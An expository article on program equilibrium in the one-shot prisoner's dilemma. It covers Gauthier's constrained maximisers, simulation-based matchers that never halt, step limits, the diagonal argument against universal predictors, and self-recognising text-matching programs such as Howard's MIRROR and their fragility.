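# Programs that recognise each other as conditional cooperators in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

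## The prisoner's dilemma played by programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Since the 1980s, game theorists and computer scientists have studied a version in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. This allows a program to be a conditional cooperator, which cooperates if its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. Two conditional cooperators can cooperate with each other even in a single round.

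### The one-shot game

In the usual story, a sheriff has locked two robbery suspects in separate cells and cannot prove the case. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long term. If both confess, both serve medium terms. If both stay silent, the court can only jail them briefly for vagrancy. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, turns the story into payoffs that run from 3 for the best result to 0 for the worst. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. The first number in each cell of the table is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

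| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets one more by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

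A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

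Letting the players move in turn does not solve the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest. But a farmer who has already received help gets 3 by staying at home the next day and only 2 by returning the favour. The other farmer foresees this, so he never offers help, and both lose their harvests. Cooperation fails even though the second player sees what the first has done, because nothing commits the second player to a policy of returning help.

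### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to resolve the dilemma by changing the players rather than the payoffs. He contrasted two kinds of person. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action has the highest payoff at the moment of choice, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who will cooperate in return and defects against everyone else.

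Suppose that each player can see which kind the other is, a condition Gauthier called transparency. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other, cooperate and get 2 each. In any pair that includes a straightforward maximiser, both players defect and get 1 each. Someone choosing which kind to be therefore gets 2 rather than 1 by being a constrained maximiser if the opponent is one too, and gets 1 either way if the opponent is not. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained maximiser's disposition because it brings the highest utility one can in practice attain in dealings with people who share it.

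All of this depends on players being able to detect each other's dispositions. A straightforward maximiser who can pass for a constrained one gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Gauthier thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can read them fairly well but not perfectly, and he worked out how reliably they must be read for constrained maximisation to be the better disposition.

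A second difficulty remains even with perfect detection. After two constrained maximisers have recognised each other, either could still get 3 by defecting at the last moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article raises the general question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. Gauthier's answer was that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Some critics, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, have found this inconsistent with the basic logic of game theory. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks they are mistaken. On Sugden's reading, payoffs record what a player prefers when choosing alone, and they do not settle by definition what a rational player does in a game. This removes the contradiction, but does not by itself give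 the constrained maximiser a reason to forgo the extra point.

A constrained maximiser responds to what its opponent is going to do in the present encounter, whereas tit-for-tat, probably the best-known strategy of reciprocity, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat won both of the tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play the dilemma against each other over many rounds. Its retaliation can hurt a defector only if there are later rounds. In a single encounter only its opening rule applies, so it cooperates with everybody and gets 0 against a defector.

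If both players in a series of games know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so straightforward maximisers defect there. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, a defection in the round before it also goes unpunished. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the first round on. Constrained maximisers who recognise each other would cooperate even in the last round.

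### Submitting a program instead of a move

A program removes the last-moment temptation to defect, because a player who has submitted one has no further choice to make, and the program follows its code. The player can be entirely selfish in choosing the program, so the ordinary theory of rational choice applies to that decision without Gauthier's revisions. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach to Gauthier's ideas in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He treated a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and Philipps reports that he wrote programs in Prolog that could recognise each other's strategies.

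The program game built on the prisoner's dilemma runs as follows.

1. The players agree on a programming language. Each writes a program in it and submits it without having seen the other's.
2. A computer runs both programs and gives each of them the other's source code as input.
3. Each program must halt and output a move, cooperate or defect.
4. The two moves take effect together, and the players receive the payoffs in the matrix.

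Let A(B) be the move that program A outputs when it receives the source code of program B. If Row submits A and Column submits B, Row plays A(B) and Column plays B(A). These moves determine Row's payoff, U₁(A, B), and Column's, U₂(A, B). The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. That is, U₁(A′, B) ≤ U₁(A, B) for every program A′, and U₂(A, B′) ≤ U₂(A, B) for every program B′. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. The definition comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, whose *Program Equilibrium* (2004) states it for any number of players and lets a program output probabilities over moves as well as a single move.

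The setting relies on the fact that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read, which Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC. The rules do not restrict what a program does with the file. For example, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies interactions between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that a program could cooperate if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a" and defect otherwise. Players would have no reason to submit such a program.

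The halting requirement in the third step means that a program must produce a move against every program the opponent might submit. A program that runs forever against even one opponent breaks the rule. Tennenholtz ensured that programs halt by using a small language without loops. For richer languages, he required each program to reach a move regardless of what the others submit, and he attached a large loss to submitting a program that does not determine a valid move.

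The moves remain simultaneous, as in the original dilemma. In the case of Hume's farmers, by contrast, the second farmer watches the first one act and then decides. A program has no move to observe when it runs, so it can only infer the opponent's move from the opponent's code. But the code contains more information than a move would, because it also determines what the opponent would have done against a different program.

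In the ordinary game, Row's choice doesn't affect Column's move, and the argument for defecting depends on that. In the program game, Column's program reads Row's, so Row can change Column's move by submitting a different program. The two simplest programs, the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, output the same move whatever they receive. If Column's program cooperates with the first and defects against the second, Row earns 2 by submitting the first and 1 by submitting the second. So although defecting still dominates cooperating as a move, the unconditional defector does not dominate the other programs. A player who wants to exploit the opponent's cooperation has to write the defection into the code, where the opponent's program may detect it.

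Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, since neither player can gain by submitting a different program against the other. But the program game also makes other equilibria possible.

Several people arrived at the setting separately. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, Howard did so in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz took it up later. Binmore also considered players modelled as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play, but he rejected cooperation in the dilemma as irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

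### Programs as dispositions

When a person says "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", the condition is ambiguous. It might be a prediction of what the other person will do, a judgement of their character, or a guess about how they would respond to a different offer. For programs, "B would cooperate with A" means exactly that B outputs cooperate when given A's source code. If the programs halt and use no random numbers, their code determines whether this is true, even if they never meet. Tennenholtz regarded it as one of the merits of program equilibrium that it grounds the meaning of conditional promises in a programming language.

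Programs also fit Gauthier's theory well because they can be transparent. His argument needs agents whose dispositions others can see, and people meet that condition only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public. A program is fully transparent if its opponent can read its source code and the code shown is the code that runs. Oesterheld studies program games mainly because some real interactions could take this form. In the interview with Filan, he imagined a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's source code. The charity could also keep the code private, in which case none of this analysis would apply.

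### What a good program has to do

A program exploits another if it defects while the other cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program A unexploitable if there is no program B for which A(B) is cooperate and B(A) is defect. An unexploitable program therefore never receives the payoff of 0.

Suppose that A is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself. A player facing A can never get 3, because A never cooperates when the player's program defects. The best remaining payoff is 2, which a copy of A already earns. Neither player can therefore gain by switching away from A, so two copies of A form a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. McAfee and Howard each found such a program, one that recognises its own text.

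The unconditional defector cannot be exploited and always halts, but it gets only 1 against its own copy. The unconditional cooperator gets 2 against its copy, but 0 against any program written to exploit it. A good conditional cooperator has to improve on both. It must reach a decision whether it meets its own copy or a stranger's program. It must also cooperate with other cooperators, preferably including those with very different code, without letting defectors exploit it. The most literal way to write such a program is to have it run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that do this may run each other forever and never reach a decision.

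## Why two conditional cooperators can fail to reach a decision

A program that runs its opponent's code and copies the result needs only two lines.

```
run the opponent's program on this program's source code
output the move that the opponent's program outputs
```

The matcher is a program that simulates its opponent and makes the same move. It does well against programs that simulate nothing. The unconditional cooperator cooperates at once, so the matcher also cooperates and both players get 2. The unconditional defector defects at once, so the matcher also defects and both get 1. No opponent can exploit the matcher, because it cooperates only after its simulation of the opponent has ended in cooperation.

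### The matcher against its own copy

Suppose that Row and Column both submit the matcher. Call Row's copy A and Column's copy B. The computer starts with Row's move, A(B).

1. A needs to know B(A), so it runs B on A's source code.
2. The simulated B needs to know A(B), so it runs A on B's source code.
3. The A inside that simulation needs to know B(A), so it runs B on A's source code.
4. The B inside that simulation needs to know A(B), so it runs A on B's source code.

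Step 3 repeats step 1 and step 4 repeats step 2, each two levels further down. A call can output a move only after the call it started has output one, and every call starts another. After a thousand calls, none has output a move. The same happens in Column's own computation. A real computer would eventually run out of memory.

Howard describes the matcher's method as the first that comes to mind for a tournament of programs that read each other, and he points out that two programs using it will compute forever. The same happens with any two programs that each run the other to the end before moving, even if they aren't copies and regardless of how they would have responded to the other's move.

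### When one player moves first

The regress disappears if the players take turns. If Row moves first, Column can copy Row's move without simulating Row. If Row knows that Column will copy, Row expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of Danielson's book, recommends such sequential dilemmas over the usual simultaneous matrix for explaining why it is hard to justify keeping an agreement.

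Taking turns removes the regress, but the second player is still tempted to defect, as with Hume's farmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article analyses a case where the second player chooses among four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player's move, or do the opposite. If the first player chooses a move without seeing the policy, the only equilibrium is that the first player defects and the second chooses "always defect".

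Nigel Howard, who is not the Howard of *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, dealt with this by adding levels. At the lowest level, each player chooses C or D. One level up, Column chooses one of the four policies for responding to Row's move. At the next level, Row chooses a response to each of Column's four policies. Suppose Column's policy is to copy, and Row cooperates with a copier and defects against the other three policies. Row then plays C, Column copies it, and both get 2. If Column switched policy, Row would defect and Column would get at most 1. If Row defected against the copier, Row would get 1. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at this level, and it remains one at every higher level.

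In this hierarchy each rule refers only to rules one level below, so working out the moves always ends, but the number of rules grows quickly. Philipps counts two moves, four rules for responding to a move, 16 rules for responding to those rules, and 65,536 at the next level. The program game has no levels. Each program receives the other's full text, and the game doesn't make either one the responder. The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises the question of how two transparent players would decide which level to play at.

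### Conditions as equations

The endless run is a fault in the matcher's procedure. To find out whether a better procedure would help, one can consider only the program's specification, meaning the result it is supposed to achieve. Let a be Row's move and b be Column's. If Row submits a matcher, the specification is a = b, and if Row submits an opposer, which does the opposite of whatever its opponent does, it is a = not b. Each pair of programs then gives two equations, and a solution is a pair of moves that satisfies both. The table lists the solutions, with Row's move first.

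| Row's program | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column is a matcher | Column is an opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Always defects** | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| **Matcher** | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| **Opposer** | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Twelve of the sixteen pairings have exactly one solution. Two matchers give a = b and b = a, which both CC and DD satisfy. A matcher and an opposer give a = b and b = not a, so a = not a, which is impossible. Two opposers give a = not b and b = not a, which both CD and DC satisfy.

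An opposer is an odd program to submit in the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes sense in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Mutual defection is the worst result there, so it is best to yield to a driver who will not swerve and to stand firm against one who will. Philipps calls this rule the bully. When two bullies meet, each waits to find out whether the other will yield or stand firm, so neither can decide. One of them can break the stalemate by adopting a rule from the next level up, which stands firm against ordinary bullies, but they are stuck again if the other does the same.

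Non-termination and indeterminacy can occur separately. Suppose a program runs its opponent to the end and then cooperates whatever the result. Its equation is b = C, so when it plays a matcher the only solution is CC, but the two programs run each other forever. The programmer can fix this by deleting the simulation, since its result doesn't affect the program's choice.

Suppose a programmer adds a check that stops the matcher's simulation when the same call comes up a second time. Two such matchers no longer run forever, but their equations hold whether both output C or both output D, so the programmer must choose the move. When a matcher meets an opposer, no choice works, because any pair of moves violates one program's specification.

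Computer scientists often represent a computation that never ends by a third value, "undefined". If a and b may take this value, then every pairing of matchers and opposers has a solution in which both are undefined, since copying or reversing an undefined result gives an undefined result. Plain nested simulation arrives at this solution.

Two matchers both do better at CC than at DD. If one of them can go first, that player can safely cooperate, knowing that the other will follow, which is why Philipps sees no difficulty here. But if they move at the same time, cooperating is good for Row only if Column has also settled on C.

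Sugden describes the same difficulty in a game with no conflict of interest. One footballer must pass to another, and both have to choose a side without communicating. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both choose left, 11 per cent if both choose right, and zero otherwise. The coach tells them both to choose right. One player replies that right is a good choice only if his team-mate also chooses it, and that the coach has given the team-mate no reason to do so either. In Sugden's view, the players need to ask what they should do together, and they cannot find the answer by reasoning from their expectations about each other.

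A programmer could write such a rule into the matcher, so that it takes the solution that is better for both when the equations have several. But a matcher with this rule gets 0 against a matcher that settles on D, so the rule is safe only if the program can detect that its opponent contains it too. Gauthier's theory leaves the same gap, since on Sugden's account a constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan provided it is assured that the others will do theirs.

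### Danielson's conditional cooperator

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson wanted robots that could play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken against one another, so he needed a version of Gauthier's strategy that produced moves. He used Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes logical rules and the computer tries to derive a goal from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* quotes his view that Prolog comes remarkably close to an "automatic argument testing machine".

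Written directly in Prolog, the matcher's rule would be that X cooperates with Y if Y cooperates with X. To derive "A cooperates with B", the computer tries to derive "B cooperates with A", which requires "A cooperates with B" again. Prolog treats a goal as false when the search for it fails, which would make defection the default, but this search never ends. Some later Prolog systems can detect a repeated goal and abandon it. Both matchers then defect, because the only support for either one's cooperation is the other's, and the system treats both goals as false.

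Danielson's conditional cooperator applies a more elaborate test than the matcher's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article formulates it, the program cooperates if the other player would cooperate if it did, and otherwise defects. Let b(x) be Column's response when Row's move is x. The matcher's equation was a = b, and the new one is a = b(C). Row's program now reaches a definite move against all four of the policies in the table:

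- If Column always cooperates, b(C) is C and Row cooperates.
- If Column always defects, b(C) is D and Row defects.
- If Column is a matcher, b(C) is C. Row cooperates and Column copies.
- If Column is an opposer, b(C) is D. Row defects, and Column, doing the opposite, cooperates and gets 0.

Philipps gets the same four answers when he rewrites Gauthier's rule so that it responds to the other player's rule instead of the other player's move.

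The test becomes circular when Row and Column submit the same program. Column's program, B, responds to a program rather than a move, so Row's program, A, cannot simply look up b(C). To find out what B would do if A cooperated, A has to work out how B would assess A, which depends on what A would do if B cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, it is unclear how a program that implements the test would move against itself, or whether it would move at all.

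Danielson constructed an approximation of the conditional cooperator that does cooperate with itself. It also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and defects against the unconditional defector. He built a similar approximation for his reciprocal cooperator, which differs in defecting against unconditional cooperators. Philipps states a general default rule that if two players follow the same rule and it does not determine what they do, they should cooperate. He credits Danielson with a restricted form of this default. A program can apply such a default only after establishing that its opponent follows the same rule, so the choice between CC and DD depends on whether the programs recognise each other.

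The approximation still fails to produce a move against some opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls such pairings incoherent. When the program does move, its payoff seems never to fall below 1, the payoff for mutual defection. That is a good result against familiar strategies, but the incoherent pairings would break the program game's rule that programs must halt.

### The coherence problem

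The same difficulty arises from Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximiser alone. If a constrained maximiser is someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers and with nobody else, the definition is circular. Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, discusses this as Gauthier's coherence problem and considers two proposed solutions, one by the philosopher Richmond Campbell and one by Danielson.

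1. To act as a constrained maximiser, Row must cooperate with Column if Column is a constrained maximiser and defect otherwise.
2. Row must therefore establish whether Column is one.
3. Column is one only if Column cooperates with constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.
4. Whether Column treats Row correctly therefore depends on whether Row is one.
5. Row is one only if Row treats Column correctly, and that depends on whether Column is one.
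6. So neither player's status is settled until the other's is, and the definition offers no independent place to start.

The argument leaves open the possibility that constrained maximisers cooperate. Every step is satisfied if both players count as constrained maximisers and both cooperate, but Row cannot infer from the definition that this is the case.

Campbell's understanding of constrained maximisation may avoid this problem. According to MacIntosh, Campbell thinks the disposition must be a kind of stable reflex that makes a person cooperate with others who have a similar reflex. Because the reflex exists before the encounter begins, Row could in principle look for it in Column directly, without first predicting Column's decision.

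MacIntosh objects that a person who cooperates by reflex does not do so voluntarily, and would rather treat the disposition as a strong preference for cooperating with people who have a similar preference. The objection has little force against a submitted program, because the player makes the voluntary choice when submitting it. But both proposals depend on similarity, since the reflex and the preference are each to cooperate with those who share it. Row still needs a test for similarity that does not lead back into the circle.

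### Step limits and default moves

The simplest fix for the endless simulation is to limit how long it runs. Howard concludes that the rules of a tournament have to make each program output a move within a set time or number of steps. A programmer can also build such a limit into the matcher itself, so that it runs its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if there is one by then, and otherwise outputs a default move.

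The limited matcher always halts. Suppose it plays against its own copy, N is 1,000, and simulating one step of another program takes ten steps. Row's program runs Column's for 1,000 steps. But Column's program needs about 10,000 steps to complete its own simulation of Row's, so Row's program reaches its limit before Column's outputs a move. The same happens to Column's program, so both output the default, and their analysis of each other does not affect the result.

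If the default is D, both defect and get 1. This pair is not a program equilibrium, because Row could get 2 by submitting the unconditional cooperator instead. Column's limited matcher would observe that this program quickly returns C and would copy that move. The limited matcher still can't be exploited, since it cooperates only after observing cooperation, but it fails to cooperate with a copy of itself, the program it should recognise most easily.

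If the default is C, two copies cooperate and get 2 each. But an opponent can exploit the limited matcher by doing nothing for more than 1,000 steps and then defecting. The matcher outputs C and gets 0, and the opponent gets 3. Raising N does not help, because the opponent can read N in the matcher's code and stall for longer. A deadline for the whole tournament does not help either, because each simulated step takes the matcher several steps of its own. The matcher cannot simulate its opponent up to the deadline, so the opponent can wait and defect in the steps that the matcher has no time to simulate.

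The matcher also cannot treat the delay as a sign of bad intent, because its own copy runs for 1,000 steps without producing a move. To tell the copy from a staller, a program would have to examine the code itself.

### Howard's hierarchy of step limits

The result may change if one program can simulate more than the other. Howard imagines "superior" programs that run on a fast computer and "inferior" ones that run on a slow computer. A superior program always has time to compute what an inferior program will do against it, and it plays the same move. Howard calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT.

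An inferior program then faces a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice. If the inferior program cooperates, the superior one has forecast this and cooperates too, so the inferior program gets 2. If it defects, it gets 1.

Howard supposes that the programmers who write the inferior programs have a listing of the superior one. Each stores the listing in their own program, which cooperates if the opponent's code matches either the listing or the program's own text, and otherwise defects. A tournament might have two copies of the superior program and two copies each of two inferior types, with every program playing every other once. If the superior program also recognises its own copies, all five of its games end in mutual cooperation and it scores 10. An inferior program gets 2 points against each superior program and 2 against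 its twin, but only 1 against each program of the other inferior type, so it scores 8.

Howard also considers dropping the fixed time limit and requiring only that each program stop eventually. This gives a hierarchy of limited matchers that default to D, one for every value of N. A program with a larger N can forecast opponents that are too slow for a program with a smaller N.

Better forecasts alone do not produce cooperation. Suppose a program with a limit of 1,000 meets one with a limit of 1,000,000, and again that simulating one step takes ten. The smaller program can follow only the first 1,000 steps of the larger one, which by then has simulated about 100 steps of its opponent and has not moved. The smaller program therefore reaches its limit and defects after about 10,000 steps. The larger program has enough time to forecast this defection correctly. It copies the defection, and both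 get 1. If the limits are closer together, say 1,000 and 5,000, both programs reach their limits and defect by default. The members of this hierarchy therefore defect against each other at every combination of limits.

When the limits are far apart, the default of the program with the smaller limit decides the outcome. If that default had been C, the program with the larger limit would have forecast C and copied it. The program that stops simulating first is like a player who moves first. When the limits are close, each program outputs its own default, and one whose default is C gets 0 against one whose default is D. Howard's inferior programs avoid these problems because they recognise the superior program's text instead of simulating it.

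Howard concludes from the hierarchy that some other program can forecast any given program's moves, however complicated that program is, and that there is no "godlike program superior to all others". The hierarchy alone does not establish the first conclusion, because a program could read N in its opponent's code, wait for N + 1 steps and then move, and no limited matcher would ever forecast it.

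The conclusion is nevertheless correct. If a program P halts against every opponent, someone can write a program Q that stores P's text and, on meeting P, runs P on Q's source code with no step limit. Because P always halts, the run ends and returns the move P actually plays against Q.

### Why no program can predict every other program

The nonexistence of a universal predictor can be proved by a diagonal argument, similar to the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to prove that no program can determine for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program Q always halts and always correctly predicts what its opponent will do against it. Someone could then write a program P that works as follows.

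1. P contains Q's forecasting code and can reproduce its own source code. (Programs can do this by storing part of their text as data, as a short BASIC program in the appendix to Howard's paper does in order to recognise itself.)
2. When its opponent is Q, P applies the forecasting code to its own source code.
3. If the forecast is C, P outputs D. If the forecast is D, P outputs C.
4. Against any other opponent, P outputs D.

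P always halts, because Q's forecasting code always does. If Q forecasts that P will cooperate, P defects, and if Q forecasts that P will defect, P cooperates. Q's forecast is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that Q forecasts correctly. Adding an exception for P to Q's code would not solve the problem, because the amended Q is a new program, and the same method produces a new P that it forecasts incorrectly. This is the same contradiction as between a matcher and an opposer, with Q's forecast in place of the matcher's move.

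Every program P can be forecast by some program, even though no single program Q can forecast them all. Q may still be right about a large class of opponents, such as all those that move within a given number of steps. The P in the proof is also unusual, because it is built to falsify one particular forecast. Two conditional cooperators are not built to do this, and their equations do have solutions.

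A conditional cooperator can also manage without a forecast for every opponent. If it cooperates only when it has established that its opponent will cooperate, and defects whenever it is unsure, it never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it, however unpredictable. If P treats such uncertainty like a forecast of defection, P cooperates and gets 0. The drawback of this caution is that the program will defect against some opponents that would have cooperated. How serious this is depends on how many opponents the program can be sure of. A program can be sure, or safe on average, without running its opponent to the end. A simulation can stop at random, and a program can search for a proof about its opponent with the help of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

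The diagonal construction is also relevant to the word "similar" in Campbell's proposal. Suppose similarity depends only on behaviour. A program then has the disposition if it always halts, cooperates with every program that has the disposition, and defects against every program that lacks it. Let R be such a program, and let V be a variant that first runs R on V's own source code. If R cooperates with V, then V defects against every opponent. If R defects against V, then V makes the same move as R against every opponent.

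In the first case, R cooperates with V, which lacks the disposition because it defects even against R. In the second case, R defects against V, which has the disposition because it behaves exactly as R does. Either way, R fails to meet the definition, so no program has the disposition. But then the definition contradicts itself, because if no program has the disposition, the unconditional defector meets the definition by defecting against every program.

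To cooperate with its own kind, a program needs a narrower criterion than identical behaviour. One such criterion is identical source code, which the program can check without running its opponent.

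## Recognising a copy by comparing program text

A text-matching program compares its opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. It does not predict what the opponent will do.

```
if the opponent's source code is identical to this program's source code, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

Howard calls this program MIRROR. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

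A program that compares its own text with its opponent's always halts. It can compare them one character at a time and stop at the first difference or when either text runs out, so its own length limits how much it has to read. Two copies avoid the matcher's endless regress because neither runs the other. For the same reason, an opponent cannot stall the comparison by running slowly.

### How a program can contain its own text

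In the small language that Tennenholtz uses, a program can refer to both players' programs by name, so the comparison fits in one line. Many languages have no such command, so the programmer has to build the program's text into the program itself. A full quotation would not work, because it would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, without end.

Howard solves this with an algorithm in plain English that has two parts. The first part is a set of instructions, and the second is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to make two checks on any proposed algorithm:

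1. Its first part must be the text that appears here in quotation marks.
2. The rest of it must be that same text, enclosed in quotation marks.

Only the algorithm itself passes both checks. The quotation contains the instructions but not itself, so it has a finite length. To supply the missing quotation, the instructions use the quoted text twice, once as it stands and once with quotation marks around it. If the instructions are 400 characters long, the whole algorithm is 802 characters long, counting the two quotation marks.

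The appendix to Howard's paper does the same in 37 lines of BASIC. Lines 10 to 180 are the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat those 18 lines as stored data, each after the word DATA, and line 370 is END. The program goes through its data twice, comparing each item with the corresponding line of the opponent's code. It puts a line number in front of each item on the first pass, and a line number and the word DATA on the second. It therefore uses the item "linenum = 0" to check both line 10 and line 190. At the first mismatch the program prints "Different Program" and stops. If it finds no mismatch, it prints "Same Program". To play the dilemma, it would output a move instead of each message, with matching changes in the data.

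The trick works in any general-purpose language, not just BASIC, because Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that a program in such a language can obtain its own source code and use it like any other data. McAfee had already applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of the article only when his own paper was about to go to print.

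### Why two copies are an equilibrium

Suppose that Row and Column both submit the same text-matching program, M. Both copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row submits a different program instead, Column's copy of M finds a difference and defects, so Row gets at most 1. The same is true for Column, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

The proof uses only the fact that A's text differs from M's. M does not need to predict A's move, so the diagonal argument against universal predictors does not affect it. Tennenholtz proves the result for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs and extends the method to equilibria of other games.

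Howard compares MIRROR with the unconditional defector in an imaginary tournament with five copies of each program, where every program plays the other nine once. Each program receives its opponent's code, so it can recognise the opponent's type but not the individual. Howard credits this idea to Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads.

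| | Games against MIRROR | Games against defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each MIRROR** | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |
| **Each defector** | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 |

MIRROR scores the same as a defector against defectors and one point more against each copy of itself. A single MIRROR in the tournament would tie with the defectors, and two would each finish ahead of them.

If every program is MIRROR, every game ends in mutual cooperation. A single invader among nine copies of MIRROR can get at most 9 points, while each copy gets 16 from playing the other copies and at least 1 from playing the invader. Howard argues that if programs reproduced according to their scores, any small group of invaders would die out within a few generations.

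### How small differences end cooperation

The rule that protects M from exploitation also makes it defect against harmless variants of itself. Howard points out that an author could copy his BASIC program, insert some extra spaces in one line and alter the corresponding DATA statement. Each program would recognise its own copies but not the other program, so the two would defect against each other although both authors wanted the same thing.

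An author who adds the spaces but forgets to update the DATA statement does even worse. The altered program still compares its opponents with the original text, so it cooperates with MIRROR. MIRROR finds the extra spaces and defects, and the author gets 0. Two copies of the altered program defect against each other, because neither matches the original text.

Rewording a program prevents a match, just as changing its spacing does. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both express the same rule, but the texts differ, so both programs defect. LaVictoire and colleagues note that the programs of Howard and McAfee, who proposed the idea independently, would also have defected against each other, given a suitable interpreter.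 Howard wrote his in BASIC, and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

In a tournament with several versions, a program's score depends on how many others use the same version. Suppose six programs use one version and four use another. Each of the six gets 2 points from each of its five copies and 1 point from each of the other four, for a total of 14. Each of the four gets 2 points from each of its three copies and 1 point from each of the other six, for a total of 12. The larger group always does better, whatever its program text. If ten authors each write their own version, every program gets 9, the same as if they had all submitted the unconditional defector.

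The definition of program equilibrium does not capture this problem. Any version of the text-matching program is in equilibrium with its own copy, so there are as many cooperative equilibria as there are ways of writing the program. The players must choose the same version without seeing each other's choice. Sugden's footballers had the same difficulty with only two options, left and right. If Row submits one version and Column another, each would gain by switching to the other's version, but they find out only after submitting their programs.

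In *Robust Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the equilibrium fragile and thinks it is unlikely to occur in practice. He says in the interview that players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text. This is much harder for people who write their programs independently and at different times, especially if the programs do more than play the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers generally want equilibria that survive changes in spacing and punctuation, but they have not formalised this requirement as a solution concept. Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist at a conference found this omission strange.

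### Repairs and what they require

A programmer can make the comparison less strict, for example by having the program delete all spaces from both texts before comparing them. Two copies that differ only in spacing would then cooperate. This is safe only in a language where spaces never affect what a program does. In Python, the indentation of a line can decide whether the line runs, so an opponent could pass the test and still defect. Even with spaces deleted, the comparison would not match a program that states the same rule in different words.

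Howard suggests comparing only the code that plays the game. His more sophisticated program finds the opponent's subroutine for the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it is identical to its own. The rest of the two programs can differ completely. They may even keep records of earlier games, provided they do not use them when they play the dilemma. Under the stricter test, such records would make them different types, because Howard counts stored data as part of a program.

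The programmers still have to agree on the exact text of the subroutine and on a common layout that shows which subroutine controls the move. Otherwise an opponent could include the right subroutine but never use it, or use it and then replace its output with a defection. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a given line of its code, since that would require solving the halting problem.

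LaVictoire and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if its opponent's text matches any entry on a list of acceptable opponents. The program's author must list only programs that will cooperate in return. Two programs can cooperate this way only if the author of each has anticipated the other, so LaVictoire and colleagues regard the list as only a partial fix. The list is also hard to maintain, because adding an entry changes the program's own text. The program then no longer matches its entry on other programs' lists, and those programs begin to defect against it.

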